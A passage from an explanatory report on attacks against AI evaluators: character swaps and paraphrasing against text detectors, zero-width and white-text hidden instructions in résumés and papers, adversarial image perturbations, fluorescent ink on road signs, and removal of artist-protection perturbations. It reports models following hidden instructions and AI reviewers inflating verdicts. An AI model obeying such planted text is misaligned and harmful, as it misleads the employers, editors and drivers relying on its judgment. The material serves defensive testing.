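|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 16% | 72% | 62% | 73% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 6% | 8% | 66% | 49% | 68% |
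| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% | 3% | 23% | 53% | 37% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% | 0% | 61% | 34% | 9% | 38% |
| Lastde | 41% | 22% | 69% | 36% | 37% | 41% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 11% | 20% | 14% | 21% |
| Log-rank | 23% | 79% | 10% | 20% | 16% | 23% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 21% |

The first seven detectors use token probabilities, and the last two are trained classifiers. Removing zero-width characters returned all nine to their level on unaltered text. Cleaning up lookalikes brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of that level, and cleaning up extra spaces brought it back to between 90% and 100%. Cleaning only returns detectors to about their original level, and five of the nine caught less than 40% of unaltered machine text.

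Cleaning can also cause false positives on unaltered human writing. The three basic steps didn't raise any detector's false positive rate, but reducing runs of spaces raised it for the RoBERTa classifier. Shill and Nandi also replaced their 47 lookalike pairs with Unicode's full list of 1,861, which raised the rate for four detectors: Binoculars, two versions of Fast-DetectGPT and the RoBERTa classifier. The full list can damage ordinary words, for example by turning a lookalike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l". That version also repaired extra spaces, which may explain the RoBERTa result but not the other three.

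The short table had an advantage in this test because it covers nearly all the swaps in RAID, the collection of texts used. It reversed 99.3% of those swaps. On a second collection, DetectRL, it reversed only 61.8%, while the full list reversed 98.0%. With the short table, detection on DetectRL recovered to only 16% to 91% of normal, partly because that collection's attack also changes words. An operator could use the short table to clean a text for scoring and the full list only to find unusual characters for a person to check.

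Mady and colleagues got similar results with their own detector. A version trained on cleaned text caught 11% of machine texts with lookalike characters and 1% of those with zero-width characters. Their best version, trained on uncleaned text but tested on cleaned text, caught 97% of each.

Cleaning the training texts made the detector worse because it turned the altered examples into exact copies of the originals. The software then discarded them as duplicates, so the detector never learned from them. Training on altered examples without cleaning new submissions gave detection rates of 86% and 74%, so a detector benefits from both altered training examples and cleaned submissions.

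Their cleaning also straightens curly quotation marks and removes soft hyphens and accents, so an operator should score a cleaned copy and keep the original. Both studies used only English, and such cleaning could destroy a text in Russian or Greek.

### Why a test must alter human texts too

The zero-width column contains some surprising gains. Log-likelihood, which averages the log probabilities of a text's tokens, caught 21% of unaltered machine texts but 95% after Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters. Anyone who altered only the machine texts in a test would conclude that the trick helps the detector.

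AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The log-likelihood detector's AUROC was 0.752 on unaltered texts and 0.996 when only the machine texts had invisible characters. When the human texts had them too, it dropped to 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the human texts as machine-written.

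The near-perfect score of 0.996 was for distinguishing texts with invisible characters from texts without them. This is probably because the repeated invisible characters soon become easy for the language model to predict, which makes any text containing them look like a chatbot's.

Across both collections, Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration. In 39 of them, the detector seemed to improve when only the machine texts were altered, but none showed a significant improvement when the human texts were altered in the same way. Fast-DetectGPT was better at telling unaltered human and machine texts apart with a larger pair of models than with GPT-Neo. But with the larger pair, it flagged 99.9% of the human texts containing invisible characters as machine-written, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo.

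Cleaning also cut log-likelihood's false positive rate on these texts from 98.5% to 1.0%. The test texts had invisible characters throughout, so a writer who copies one or two from a web page is probably much less likely to be wrongly flagged. Still, an operator should ask a vendor for the false positive rate on altered human text, since a high detection rate on altered machine text may mean only that the product flags anything unusual.

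### What an odd character proves

Many honest documents contain unusual characters. Creo and Pudasaini point out that scientific articles often use Greek symbols. Graves (2026) notes in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that several Indian scripts and some emoji need zero-width characters to display properly. Word processors insert curly quotes and soft hyphens, and copied text can bring invisible characters with it. A bilingual writer can also type the wrong letter by accident, because the Cyrillic "с" and the Latin "c" are on the same key of the standard Russian keyboard.

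Such characters also occur in unaltered text. Shill and Nandi's short table changed 60 of 2,160 unmodified RAID documents (2.8%), and their full Unicode list changed 330 (15.3%). Suppose a school flags every essay that contains a character from the short table, and 1% of students have swapped letters on purpose. Even if the check catches all of them, the share of flagged essays that were altered on purpose is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.028 × 0.99), or about 27%. With the full list, it would be about 6%. Both figures could be lower at a school with many multilingual students.

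A deliberate swap doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the text either. Some writers swap characters to defeat a plagiarism check, and others do it for privacy. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) proposes lookalike letters as a defense against software meant to identify an author by writing style.

Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, flags hidden text and replaced characters. According to *Integrity Flags in the new, enhanced Similarity Report*, the software restores the original characters before it looks for matching sources, and a flag does not necessarily indicate a problem. Yet the guide also describes replaced characters as an attempt to interrupt a match, which assumes an intent that the software can't check. The guide covers only the comparison with other texts, so it doesn't establish whether Turnitin's AI-writing score has the same protection.

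Universities give their staff similar warnings. Oxford Brookes University's *What are Turnitin flags in Feedback Studio* reports a false hidden-text flag from the university's own tests. The University of Dundee's *Interpret the similarity report and flags* warns that the flags can pick out innocent as well as suspect activity.

A flag shows that the file contains unusual characters, but not who put them there or why. Their pattern is better evidence, because Cyrillic letters inside hundreds of English words are hard to produce by accident, while Greek letters in a formula are normal. A teacher can ask the student for the original file and its editing history. Scoring the essay before and after cleaning shows whether the characters affected the result, but a high score on the cleaned copy is only a detector's estimate. Some conferences avoid AI-text detectors altogether.

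### Rewording leaves nothing to clean

Rewording a chatbot's essay also changes the tokens, but it uses only ordinary characters. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30%, and the rates of all seven probability-based detectors fell by more than half, because the synonyms were less likely words than the chatbot's own. The rates of the two trained classifiers fell less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. Cleaning the text did not reverse these losses.

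Rewriting whole sentences has less consistent effects. When Shill and Nandi used DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts at the 1% threshold. Binoculars' detection rate fell only from 74% to 68%, but log-likelihood's fell from 21% to 6%. AUROC still rose for five detectors, because it depends on every machine text's score, while detection at 1% counts only those that score above nearly all human texts. The paraphraser left traces of its own that raised many low scores, but fewer texts scored high enough to be caught.

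Other studies show similar gains for detectors. Creanga and Dinu asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, to make machine text sound more human. After three rounds, their detector still flagged 95% of it, but the detector also flags most human abstracts, which might explain the high rate. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a light rewrite by another small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to tell from human text. A heavier rewrite lowered detection, in the worst case from 99.5% to 67.5%.

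Deliberate evasion is more of a threat. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites research in which paraphrasing guided by a detector's scores got past even robust detectors. Some ordinary uses of chatbots also make detectors less accurate. *ARB* (2026) reports that the accuracy of trained detectors fell by 12 to 13 percentage points on ChatGPT's translations, summaries and paraphrases.

ARB also includes human texts that a language model has rewritten. According to *Humanized but Still True?*, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars detected only 15 to 31% of these, compared with 91 to 94% of text that a model wrote from scratch. Whether the low rate is a failure depends on the operator's rules, since a school that lets students polish their own essays with a chatbot may not want those essays flagged.

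### How language models read altered text

An evaluator built on a language model has to understand a text to judge it, so altered characters could also interfere with its understanding. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, hoping to make exam questions useless to students who paste them into a chatbot. They inserted one or more invisible characters after every visible one. With one insertion each, "the" becomes six tokens, three for the letters and three for the invisible characters.

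The table shows the share of school-level math problems that four models answered correctly. DeepSeek-Reasoner and the two Qwen3 models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | No noise | One invisible character per visible one | Three per visible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4% | 79.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
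| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

Splitting words into single letters caused little of this damage. When Zhuo and colleagues did that without adding noise, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Telling Qwen3-30B to start by removing the meaningless characters raised its accuracy with one insertion from 57.5% to 72.8%.

Insertions did more harm in longer texts. When a long, irrelevant passage preceded the problem, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one insertion dropped to 22.3%, although the same passage did not lower accuracy without noise. Essays and résumés are usually longer than a math problem, so an evaluator might make more errors on them. Larger models within a family handled the noise better, and current ones may do better still. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by cleaning the text before the model receives it.

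Invisible characters can also carry a message. Graves hid instructions this way in trivia questions and tested whether five models would follow them. The hidden text told the model to give an answer other than the correct one. He counted a trial as compliance only if the model gave the hidden answer and not the correct one. In half of the test conditions, the model could write and run code.

| Model | Followed the hidden text, no code tool | Followed the hidden text, with code tool |
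|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool mattered because a model could write a short program to decode the message instead of working it out from the tokens. But these averages cover 8,308 answers under very different conditions. In many trials, the operator told the model that a hidden message was present, and sometimes how to decode it. When the operator gave no such hints, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0% and 11% with it. With both hints and the tool, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible models.

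An applicant controls the résumé but not the employer's instructions, so the figures without hints are the relevant ones for most screening systems. The risk is greater when an outsider can also write part of the instructions, such as the description of an add-on tool that the model uses.

Graves recommends removing the characters that carry such messages before the text reaches the model. He advises against deleting every zero-width character, since that would damage names and sentences in scripts that need them. An employer can also turn off code execution in a system that only scores résumés, since scoring doesn't require it.

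## Checking images, sound and physical objects

Software can detect a swapped letter from its character code, but it can't detect the tiny pixel changes of an adversarial perturbation from their brightness values, because the same values occur in unaltered photographs.

### How small changes add up

Many image models take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the model receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If these numbers run from 0 to 1, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file is 1/255.

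The simplest kind of model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model accepts a picture when the total is above 0, and its weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.001. Someone who knows the weights can raise every number that has a positive weight by 2/255 and lower every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the score up, and it rises by

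150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

A picture that scored −0.5 would now score 0.68, and the model would accept it, even though no pixel value has changed by more than two steps out of 255.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.001, the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003, nearly 400 times less than with a deliberate change. A model can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still be easy to mislead on purpose, so a vendor's tests on noisy pictures are no evidence of protection against deliberate attacks.

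For a real neural network, an attacker can find the right direction for each number with the gradient-sign formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- x is the original picture as a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered one.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise as each number in x rises.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry: +1, −1 or 0.
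- ε (epsilon) is the size of the change, 2/255 in the example.

In the simple model, the score replaces the loss and the score's gradient is the list of weights, so the formula gives the same changes as before. To make a model give a particular wrong answer, an attacker measures the loss against that answer and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such perturbations in 2013 and found that those computed for one network often worked on another. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the formula in 2014 and explained that many tiny effects add up. A network's gradient is accurate only close to the original picture, so later attacks usually take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within ε.

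The method also works on sound. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open speech-recognition system, transcribed phrases of their choice. They had full access to the model, and the alterations failed when the recordings were played aloud.

### Misleading a model from the outside

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. An attacker can instead compute the change on open models and hope that it also works on the private one.

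*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested how often this works. They altered the first picture in each of 100 pairs so that a model would describe the second picture instead. In one case, three commercial models described a picture of a pizza as elephants. They computed the changes using eight open image encoders, the parts of a model that turn a picture into vectors. One version of the method never contacts the target model, while the other first sends it 121 queries per picture, at a cost of about 15 to 21 cents.

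| Largest change to any number | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Yes | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | Yes | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | Yes | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255 | No | 93% | 81% | 64% |

The attack needs much larger changes than the simple model required. A change of 16/255 is about 6% of the full brightness range and may show as faint texture in plain areas such as sky. Smaller changes had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

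The success rates also depend on what counts as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate how closely the description of the altered picture matched that of the target, and they counted scores of at least 0.3 out of 1 as successes. Human judges agreed with the result at this low threshold for 94% of 300 answers. With a threshold of 0.7, the rates for the version with queries fall to 45%, 40% and 11%. The models usually got the main subject wrong, but they much less often described the target closely. It is therefore easier to make a picture pass as something else than to get a specific, detailed reading.

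Two earlier methods had misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 9% and 20% of cases. The new method misled it in 64%, without querying it and after about six minutes of computing per picture. Having Claude reason at length before answering only lowered the rate to 60%. An operator who saw only the earlier figures might have wrongly thought the model was safe. Newer models may do better or worse, but their results against known attacks will also be weak evidence of how well they resist new ones.

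### Raising a score with a picture

Most people who game an evaluator want a better score, not a wrong description. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that rate how well a picture matches a text. They used the gradients of open models to alter 750 pictures from the image generator DALL-E 3, changing pixel values by at most 8/255. The judges ran on two small open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and used six methods of producing a score out of 100.

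Qwen2.5-VL's average scores rose by 9 to 14 points under all six methods. LLaVA's results varied far more. Its average rose from 63.0 to 98.6 when the score was its probability of answering "yes" to a question about the match. When LLaVA wrote out a rating, one method's average rose only from 89.2 to 89.9, but the same method gave blurred pictures 89.3, so its stability doesn't indicate good judgment. Random noise changed no average by more than one point, as expected if its effects cancel out.

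Zhao, Khan and colleagues applied the idea to peer review in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (June 2026). They altered figures in scientific papers, left the text alone and asked AI reviewers for scores. The figure tests used 120 papers from a collection of mostly rejected or poorly reviewed submissions. Each reviewer rated eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, from 1 to 10, and the published score increases are sums over all eight.

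| Access to the reviewing model | Reviewers tested | Increase in total score | Average per aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to its weights | Three open models of about 7 billion parameters | 9.2 to 14.1 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| None, with changes computed on another small model | The same three | 6.3 to 12.5 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| None, with changes computed on a small model | Three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters | 5.0 to 8.9 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

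An increase of 14 points over eight scales averages less than two points on each, but even one point per scale could lift a borderline paper. Zhao and colleagues describe the first row as an upper bound, because a real author wouldn't have the reviewer model's weights. The other rows are closer to a real author's situation if the journal uses an open model.

They conclude that authors could reliably manipulate other state-of-the-art reviewers. The figure tests don't establish this, because they used only open models as reviewers. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were tested only with written instructions, not altered figures. The results on pizzas and elephants make transfer to commercial reviewers plausible, but those attacks needed larger changes and affected how a model interpreted a photograph, not how it evaluated a chart.

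An editor can have the model score each paper twice, once with its figures and once without. This doubles the cost, and a good figure can legitimately raise a score, so a gap between the two scores is only a reason for someone to examine the figures. The check works even if the author knows about it, because changing a figure's pixels can't affect the score the model gives without the figures.

Zhao and colleagues propose a different check that compares each figure with a library of known manipulated ones and asks a language model about the closest matches. It caught 90.3% of altered figures. The published false positive rate is "0.10", which could mean 0.1% or 10% because the table mixes percentages and fractions. If 1% of figures were altered, about 90% of flagged figures would be altered ones at the lower rate, but only about 8% at the higher rate. The reported accuracy of 93.5% fits the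 lower rate if two thirds of the test figures were altered, as in the study's main test. Some test attacks used templates missing from the library, but those are easier to handle than figures computed to avoid a match by an author who has studied the library.

### Re-encoding, second opinions and training

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people rarely notice, so it might also remove a perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried it and other simple treatments on 50 altered pictures. The table shows how many of the pictures still misled each model.

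| Treatment | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighboring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Compression and resizing took almost no effort but gave almost no protection. They worked slightly better on the scientific figures, where using both reduced the average score increase from 12.2 to 8.9 points for one method and by a similar proportion for the other two. Commercial services also process uploaded pictures in ways outsiders can't see. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 of their pictures by hand to the three companies' websites, and 92% worked. That is higher than the 79% average in their main test without queries, so the selected pictures may have been unusually effective.

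*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defense for two models that control robots from camera images. Even at the strongest setting, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other, compared with baselines of 23% and 14% on unaltered images. The attack wasn't limited to tiny pixel changes, so there was less reason to expect compression to remove it.

Averaging and median filters work better because they smooth out the pattern over neighboring pixels, but they also remove detail from unaltered pictures. In Wang and colleagues' tests, blurring lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average ratings of unaltered pictures by up to 12 points out of 100. An operator could smooth a second copy of a picture and look for a large change in the verdict. The operator would have to set the cutoff using unaltered pictures, since smoothing changes their scores too.

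An attacker who expects a picture to be compressed or smoothed can compute a change that works on average across many copies treated that way. The results in the table come from pictures that weren't prepared for those filters, so the filters would probably do worse against an attacker who had planned for them. Zhao and colleagues used three different attack methods because a defense tuned to one method can look strong but fail against another.

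An operator can also ask several models to describe a picture and look for disagreement. The pictures made without queries misled GPT-5 in 93% of cases, Gemini in 81% and Claude in 64%. At least 93 + 81 + 64 − 200 = 38 of the 100 pictures, and at most 64, must have misled all three, so comparing the descriptions would have missed at least 38% of the manipulated pictures. It would also have tripled the cost and flagged some unaltered pictures on which the models disagree. An attacker who knows about the check has little to change, because these attacks already use several open models to find changes that transfer.

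Adversarial training makes the model itself more resistant. The developer computes perturbations during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. According to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), a standard version of LLaVA failed almost completely under perturbations of 8/255, while versions with adversarially trained image encoders kept more of their ability to describe pictures and answer questions. The newest training method beat an earlier one by only 1.4% on questions, so progress between methods is slow. An operator can't add this protection to a commercial model from the outside, but can ask the vendor which kinds of change the training covered and how large they were.

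### Invisible ink on road signs

A perturbation on a physical object has to work under changing light and from different distances and angles, while one in a file stays exactly as the attacker computed it. In *The Fluorescent Veil*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) put literal invisible ink on traffic signs. The ink is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow, which changes how a recognition model classifies the sign.

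*ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the tests in detail. The researchers placed signs on a closed road and filmed them with the dashcam of a Tesla Model Y. They ran the video through research models on a computer, so the tests don't show how the Tesla's own software would have reacted. The table gives the share of video frames in which the attack worked, as a range across the models tested.

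| Light on the sign (lux) | Blank sign read as STOP | Existing sign not detected | Sign mistaken for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98–99% | 88–92% | 99–100% |
| 500 | 93–99% | 80–84% | 95–99% |
| 1,000 | 88–95% | 65–69% | 92–94% |
| 2,000 | 86–94% | 48–54% | 84–91% |
| 3,000 | 83–90% | 26–31% | 75–84% |

The headline success rate of 98.31% comes from the dimmest condition. Office lighting is typically about 500 lux, and outdoor light on a clear day is more than 10,000. Yuan and colleagues say they can make a blank sign read as STOP even in clear daylight, but the brightest condition in the table is well below daylight levels.

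The distance tests were run at about 200 lux, with the camera up to 20 meters from the sign. One simple model misread the sign in more than 91% of frames at every distance, while another's error rate fell to between 70% and 77% at the far end of the range. Angle mattered little except at the extremes. Speed made a bigger difference. When the car went from standstill to 15 km/h, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 83% against one detector and from 91% to 77% against another. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 meters in about 1.4 seconds, so to be useful at that speed, a system has to read signs from farther away than the tests covered.

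The attack also has practical limits. The lamp has to be fairly close to the sign because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light. The ink becomes easier to see over several days, although Yuan and colleagues report that people in passing vehicles still wouldn't notice it. Their project website, *The Fluorescent Veil*, claims that drivers notice nothing even while the lamp is on. That is surprising because the ink works by giving off visible light, so it is safer to conclude only that the ink is hard to see when the lamp is off. A maintenance crew could probably find it with a suitable ultraviolet lamp.

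Yuan and colleagues also tried five software defenses, including smoothing and adversarial training. None reduced the attack's success rate by more than 2.5 percentage points, and the attack still succeeded at least 96.72% of the time. All eight models started at about 99% accuracy, but adversarial training lowered seven of them to below 40%, and randomly switching off parts of the network left all eight below 60% on normal signs. Yuan and colleagues think adversarial training failed because an attacker can vary the color and position of the glowing marks, so the models never learned a general pattern.

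Hardware can block some attacks more easily. Most commercial cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light, so an earlier attack that used infrared lasers is easy to counter, even if the attacker understands the model well. The filter doesn't help against fluorescent ink, because the ink glows in visible light. Another earlier attack used a sticker that took effect only when the attacker played a sound signal, but it required expensive equipment, and background noise could disrupt it.

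Yuan and colleagues suggest checking signs against a detailed digital map. Ink on a sign can't change the map, so this check works even if the attacker knows about it. The difficulties are keeping the map up to date and deciding what the car should do when the map and camera don't match. A temporary stop sign at roadworks may be missing from the map, and a car that didn't stop for it would be dangerous.

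### Artists who alter their own pictures

Artists use perturbations to protect their work from image generators, which can learn to imitate an artist from pictures posted online. Two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade, add perturbations that make the pictures harder to learn from. Artists had downloaded the programs almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

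Glaze hides an artist's style from image generators. The survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains that Glaze compares the artwork with a copy in a different style, then computes a small change to the artwork that brings a model's representation of it closer to that of the copy. Glaze limits the visible difference so that the picture looks the same to people. A generator trained on the altered picture learns the wrong style. Nightshade is more aggressive, since it aims to corrupt what a generator learns about a subject. Its altered pictures still match their captions to people but resemble something else to the model.

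*Glaze* (2023), which introduced the first program, reports that the protection survived smoothing. It also acknowledges that a generator can still learn from older works the artist posted unprotected, and that nobody can guarantee the protection will hold against future methods.

Those methods soon arrived. *GLEAN* (2024) describes several ways of removing the perturbation, including adding noise and having an image model rebuild the picture. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, and *GLEAN* reports promising results against that version as well. In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, in *LightShed*, went further. Because the protection programs are public, they could produce as many protected pictures as they liked and train a model to recognize the added pattern. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the unprotected ones. It then estimates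 the perturbation and subtracts it, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out:

cleaned picture = protected picture − estimated perturbation.

Detection alone would not have defeated Nightshade. *Nightshade* (2023) argued that if companies learned to spot its pictures, they would leave them out of training, and the program would then work as a "do-not-train" filter. Many artists would be happy with that. Removing the perturbation is the greater threat, since it lets a company train on the picture. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost, as a company may need to process millions or billions of pictures.

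Newer protection may be harder to remove. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports a perturbation that makes models trained on the protected images perform close to random guessing, even after JPEG compression. But Glaze survived smoothing before LightShed defeated it, so a protection that survives simple treatments may still fail against a model trained to remove it.

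Artists also have to choose their protection first. They can protect new pictures with an updated program, but they can't replace copies that a company has already downloaded, and the company can wait for a better removal method. An operator who checks submissions is in the same position as the company. If submitters rely on a public program, the operator can run it on sample pictures and train a detector on the results, as Foerster and colleagues did. This takes time and technical skill, and the detector may stop working when submitters switch to a program it wasn't trained on.

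## Testing whether a hidden instruction changes the verdict

An editor who finds a hidden instruction in a manuscript knows what the author wanted, but not whether the instruction would have worked. Most of the evidence on this question comes from peer review, where researchers have run many controlled tests since the practice came to light in 2025.

### The 18 preprints

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a server where scientists post work before peer review. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten asked only for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline for the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention.

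The same search found nothing on four other preprint servers. The true number is probably higher than 18, because a search finds only the phrases it looks for. An author could also hide text in the version sent to a conference and leave it out of the public one.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who let AI do their work. Many journals forbid reviewers to use AI, and reviewers do break these rules. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI reviewing and another 32% allowed it under conditions.

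Lin replies that a real trap, like some conference organizers' hidden instructions, would expose the use of AI without benefiting the author. The instructions in the preprints consistently benefited the authors, and they would make poor traps because a glowing review doesn't reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it. Lin considers them a questionable research practice rather than misconduct, partly because their near-identical wording suggests that authors copied it from one another. But ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct for 2026, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*.

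### How to run a sound test

An editor or a vendor can test a reviewing system by following five rules:

1. Submit the same paper with and without the hidden text, and change nothing else.
2. Run each version many times, because a model can judge the same paper differently on each run.
3. Upload the kind of file that authors submit, so that the text has to survive the system's own text extraction.
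4. Test every model that reviewers are likely to use, with realistic reviewing instructions.
5. Count a success only when the verdict changes. A rise from 3 to 4 out of 10 makes no difference to a paper that the journal rejects at either score.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, then with five runs per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.7 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.44, so a gap of less than about 0.9 points could easily be chance. With 30 runs per version, the standard error falls to 0.7 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.18. Even if the hidden text changes none of 30 verdicts, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be almost 10%.

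The test also needs papers that the system rejects when they contain no hidden instruction. If the system already accepts nearly every paper, a hidden request for acceptance can change very few verdicts.

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, come close to this procedure. They made three more versions of one urology manuscript, with flaws planted in the methods, results or discussion. Three small commercial models reviewed the manuscripts with and without white text praising the article, 30 times in each condition. Average scores out of 5 rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude 3 Haiku. For all three models, recommendations to accept rose from none of the reviews to nearly all of them.

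The hidden text also made the reviews less useful: the share that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. When the reviewing instructions called for strict criticism, GPT-4o mini still accepted almost nothing, but it recommended only minor revisions for every manuscript. A test that records only "accept" or "not accept" would not have shown this. The study's main weaknesses are that it used a single base manuscript and models that were already old when it appeared.

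### Why the first results disagreed

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested one of the instructions found in the preprints. They added it in white text to two papers that ICLR had rejected, uploaded the PDFs to GPT-4o and asked for a rating out of 10, five times for each version. With the instruction, the average rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The reviews still listed weaknesses, despite the hidden instruction not to. When they asked GPT-4o whether it had received the hidden text, its answer confirmed that it had.

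They then wrote two instructions of their own and tested them on 26 rejected papers, again giving GPT-4o the text inside a PDF. They used four reviewing prompts written by working researchers and ran each combination ten times, for 1,040 reviews per condition. The clean papers received an average rating of 7.93, and the two instructions raised it to 9.79 and 9.01. The weak result in the first test therefore reflects that particular instruction more than GPT-4o's resistance.

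Even the successful instructions may not have changed many verdicts. An 8 means "accept" on ICLR's scale, so GPT-4o was close to accepting these rejected papers without the hidden instructions.

Keuper found the same leniency in a larger test. He had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, once with no added text, once with a favorable instruction and once with an unfavorable one. The table shows the share of ratings that favored acceptance for seven of the models.

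| Model | No instruction | Favorable instruction | Unfavorable instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers gave accepting ratings 43% of the time. Mistral Medium did so 99% of the time with no instruction, which would make it useless to a journal even if nobody manipulated it. A favorable instruction raised its rate by only one percentage point, to 100%. GPT-5 mini is the only model in the table for which a favorable instruction made a very large difference. The unfavorable column is better evidence that the added text controlled the result, because the acceptance rates had plenty of room to fall.

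Keuper converted the papers to plain text, then placed the instruction at the beginning. His experiment therefore shows what an instruction can do once it reaches the model in a prominent position. It doesn't test whether hidden text gets lost during conversion, which he checked separately on a sample file.

In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) put tiny white text in real PDFs, extracted it with a common tool and tried 15 types of instruction on 13 models, including GPT-5 mini. Keuper's study and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* also tested GPT-5 mini, with very different results.

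| Study | How the instruction reached GPT-5 mini | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keuper | Directly, in front of the converted paper | Acceptance rose from 54% to 100% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | As white text at the end of a PDF | No increase in acceptance with any of the 15 types |
| *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* | Through an altered font at the start of the paper | About 8% of papers rated below 8 rose to 8 or more |

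The wording, the papers and the scoring rules also differed, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Sahoo and colleagues based the verdict on the sum of seven scores, which may be harder to push over a threshold than one overall rating. Some of GPT-5 mini's totals rose, by an average of up to 1.84 points out of 35, but not enough to get more papers accepted. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a reviewer that is robust in one setting may be vulnerable with a different model, prompt or pipeline. A vendor's claim that its model "resists prompt injection" therefore means little unless the vendor tested the whole product.

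### Whether a warning helps

The easiest defense is to tell the model to ignore any recommendation it finds in the manuscript. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 medical manuscripts, uploaded to four chat services as Word files. Each model first gave a verdict on the clean file. The researchers then added white text arguing for the opposite verdict and asked again, first without this defense and then with it.

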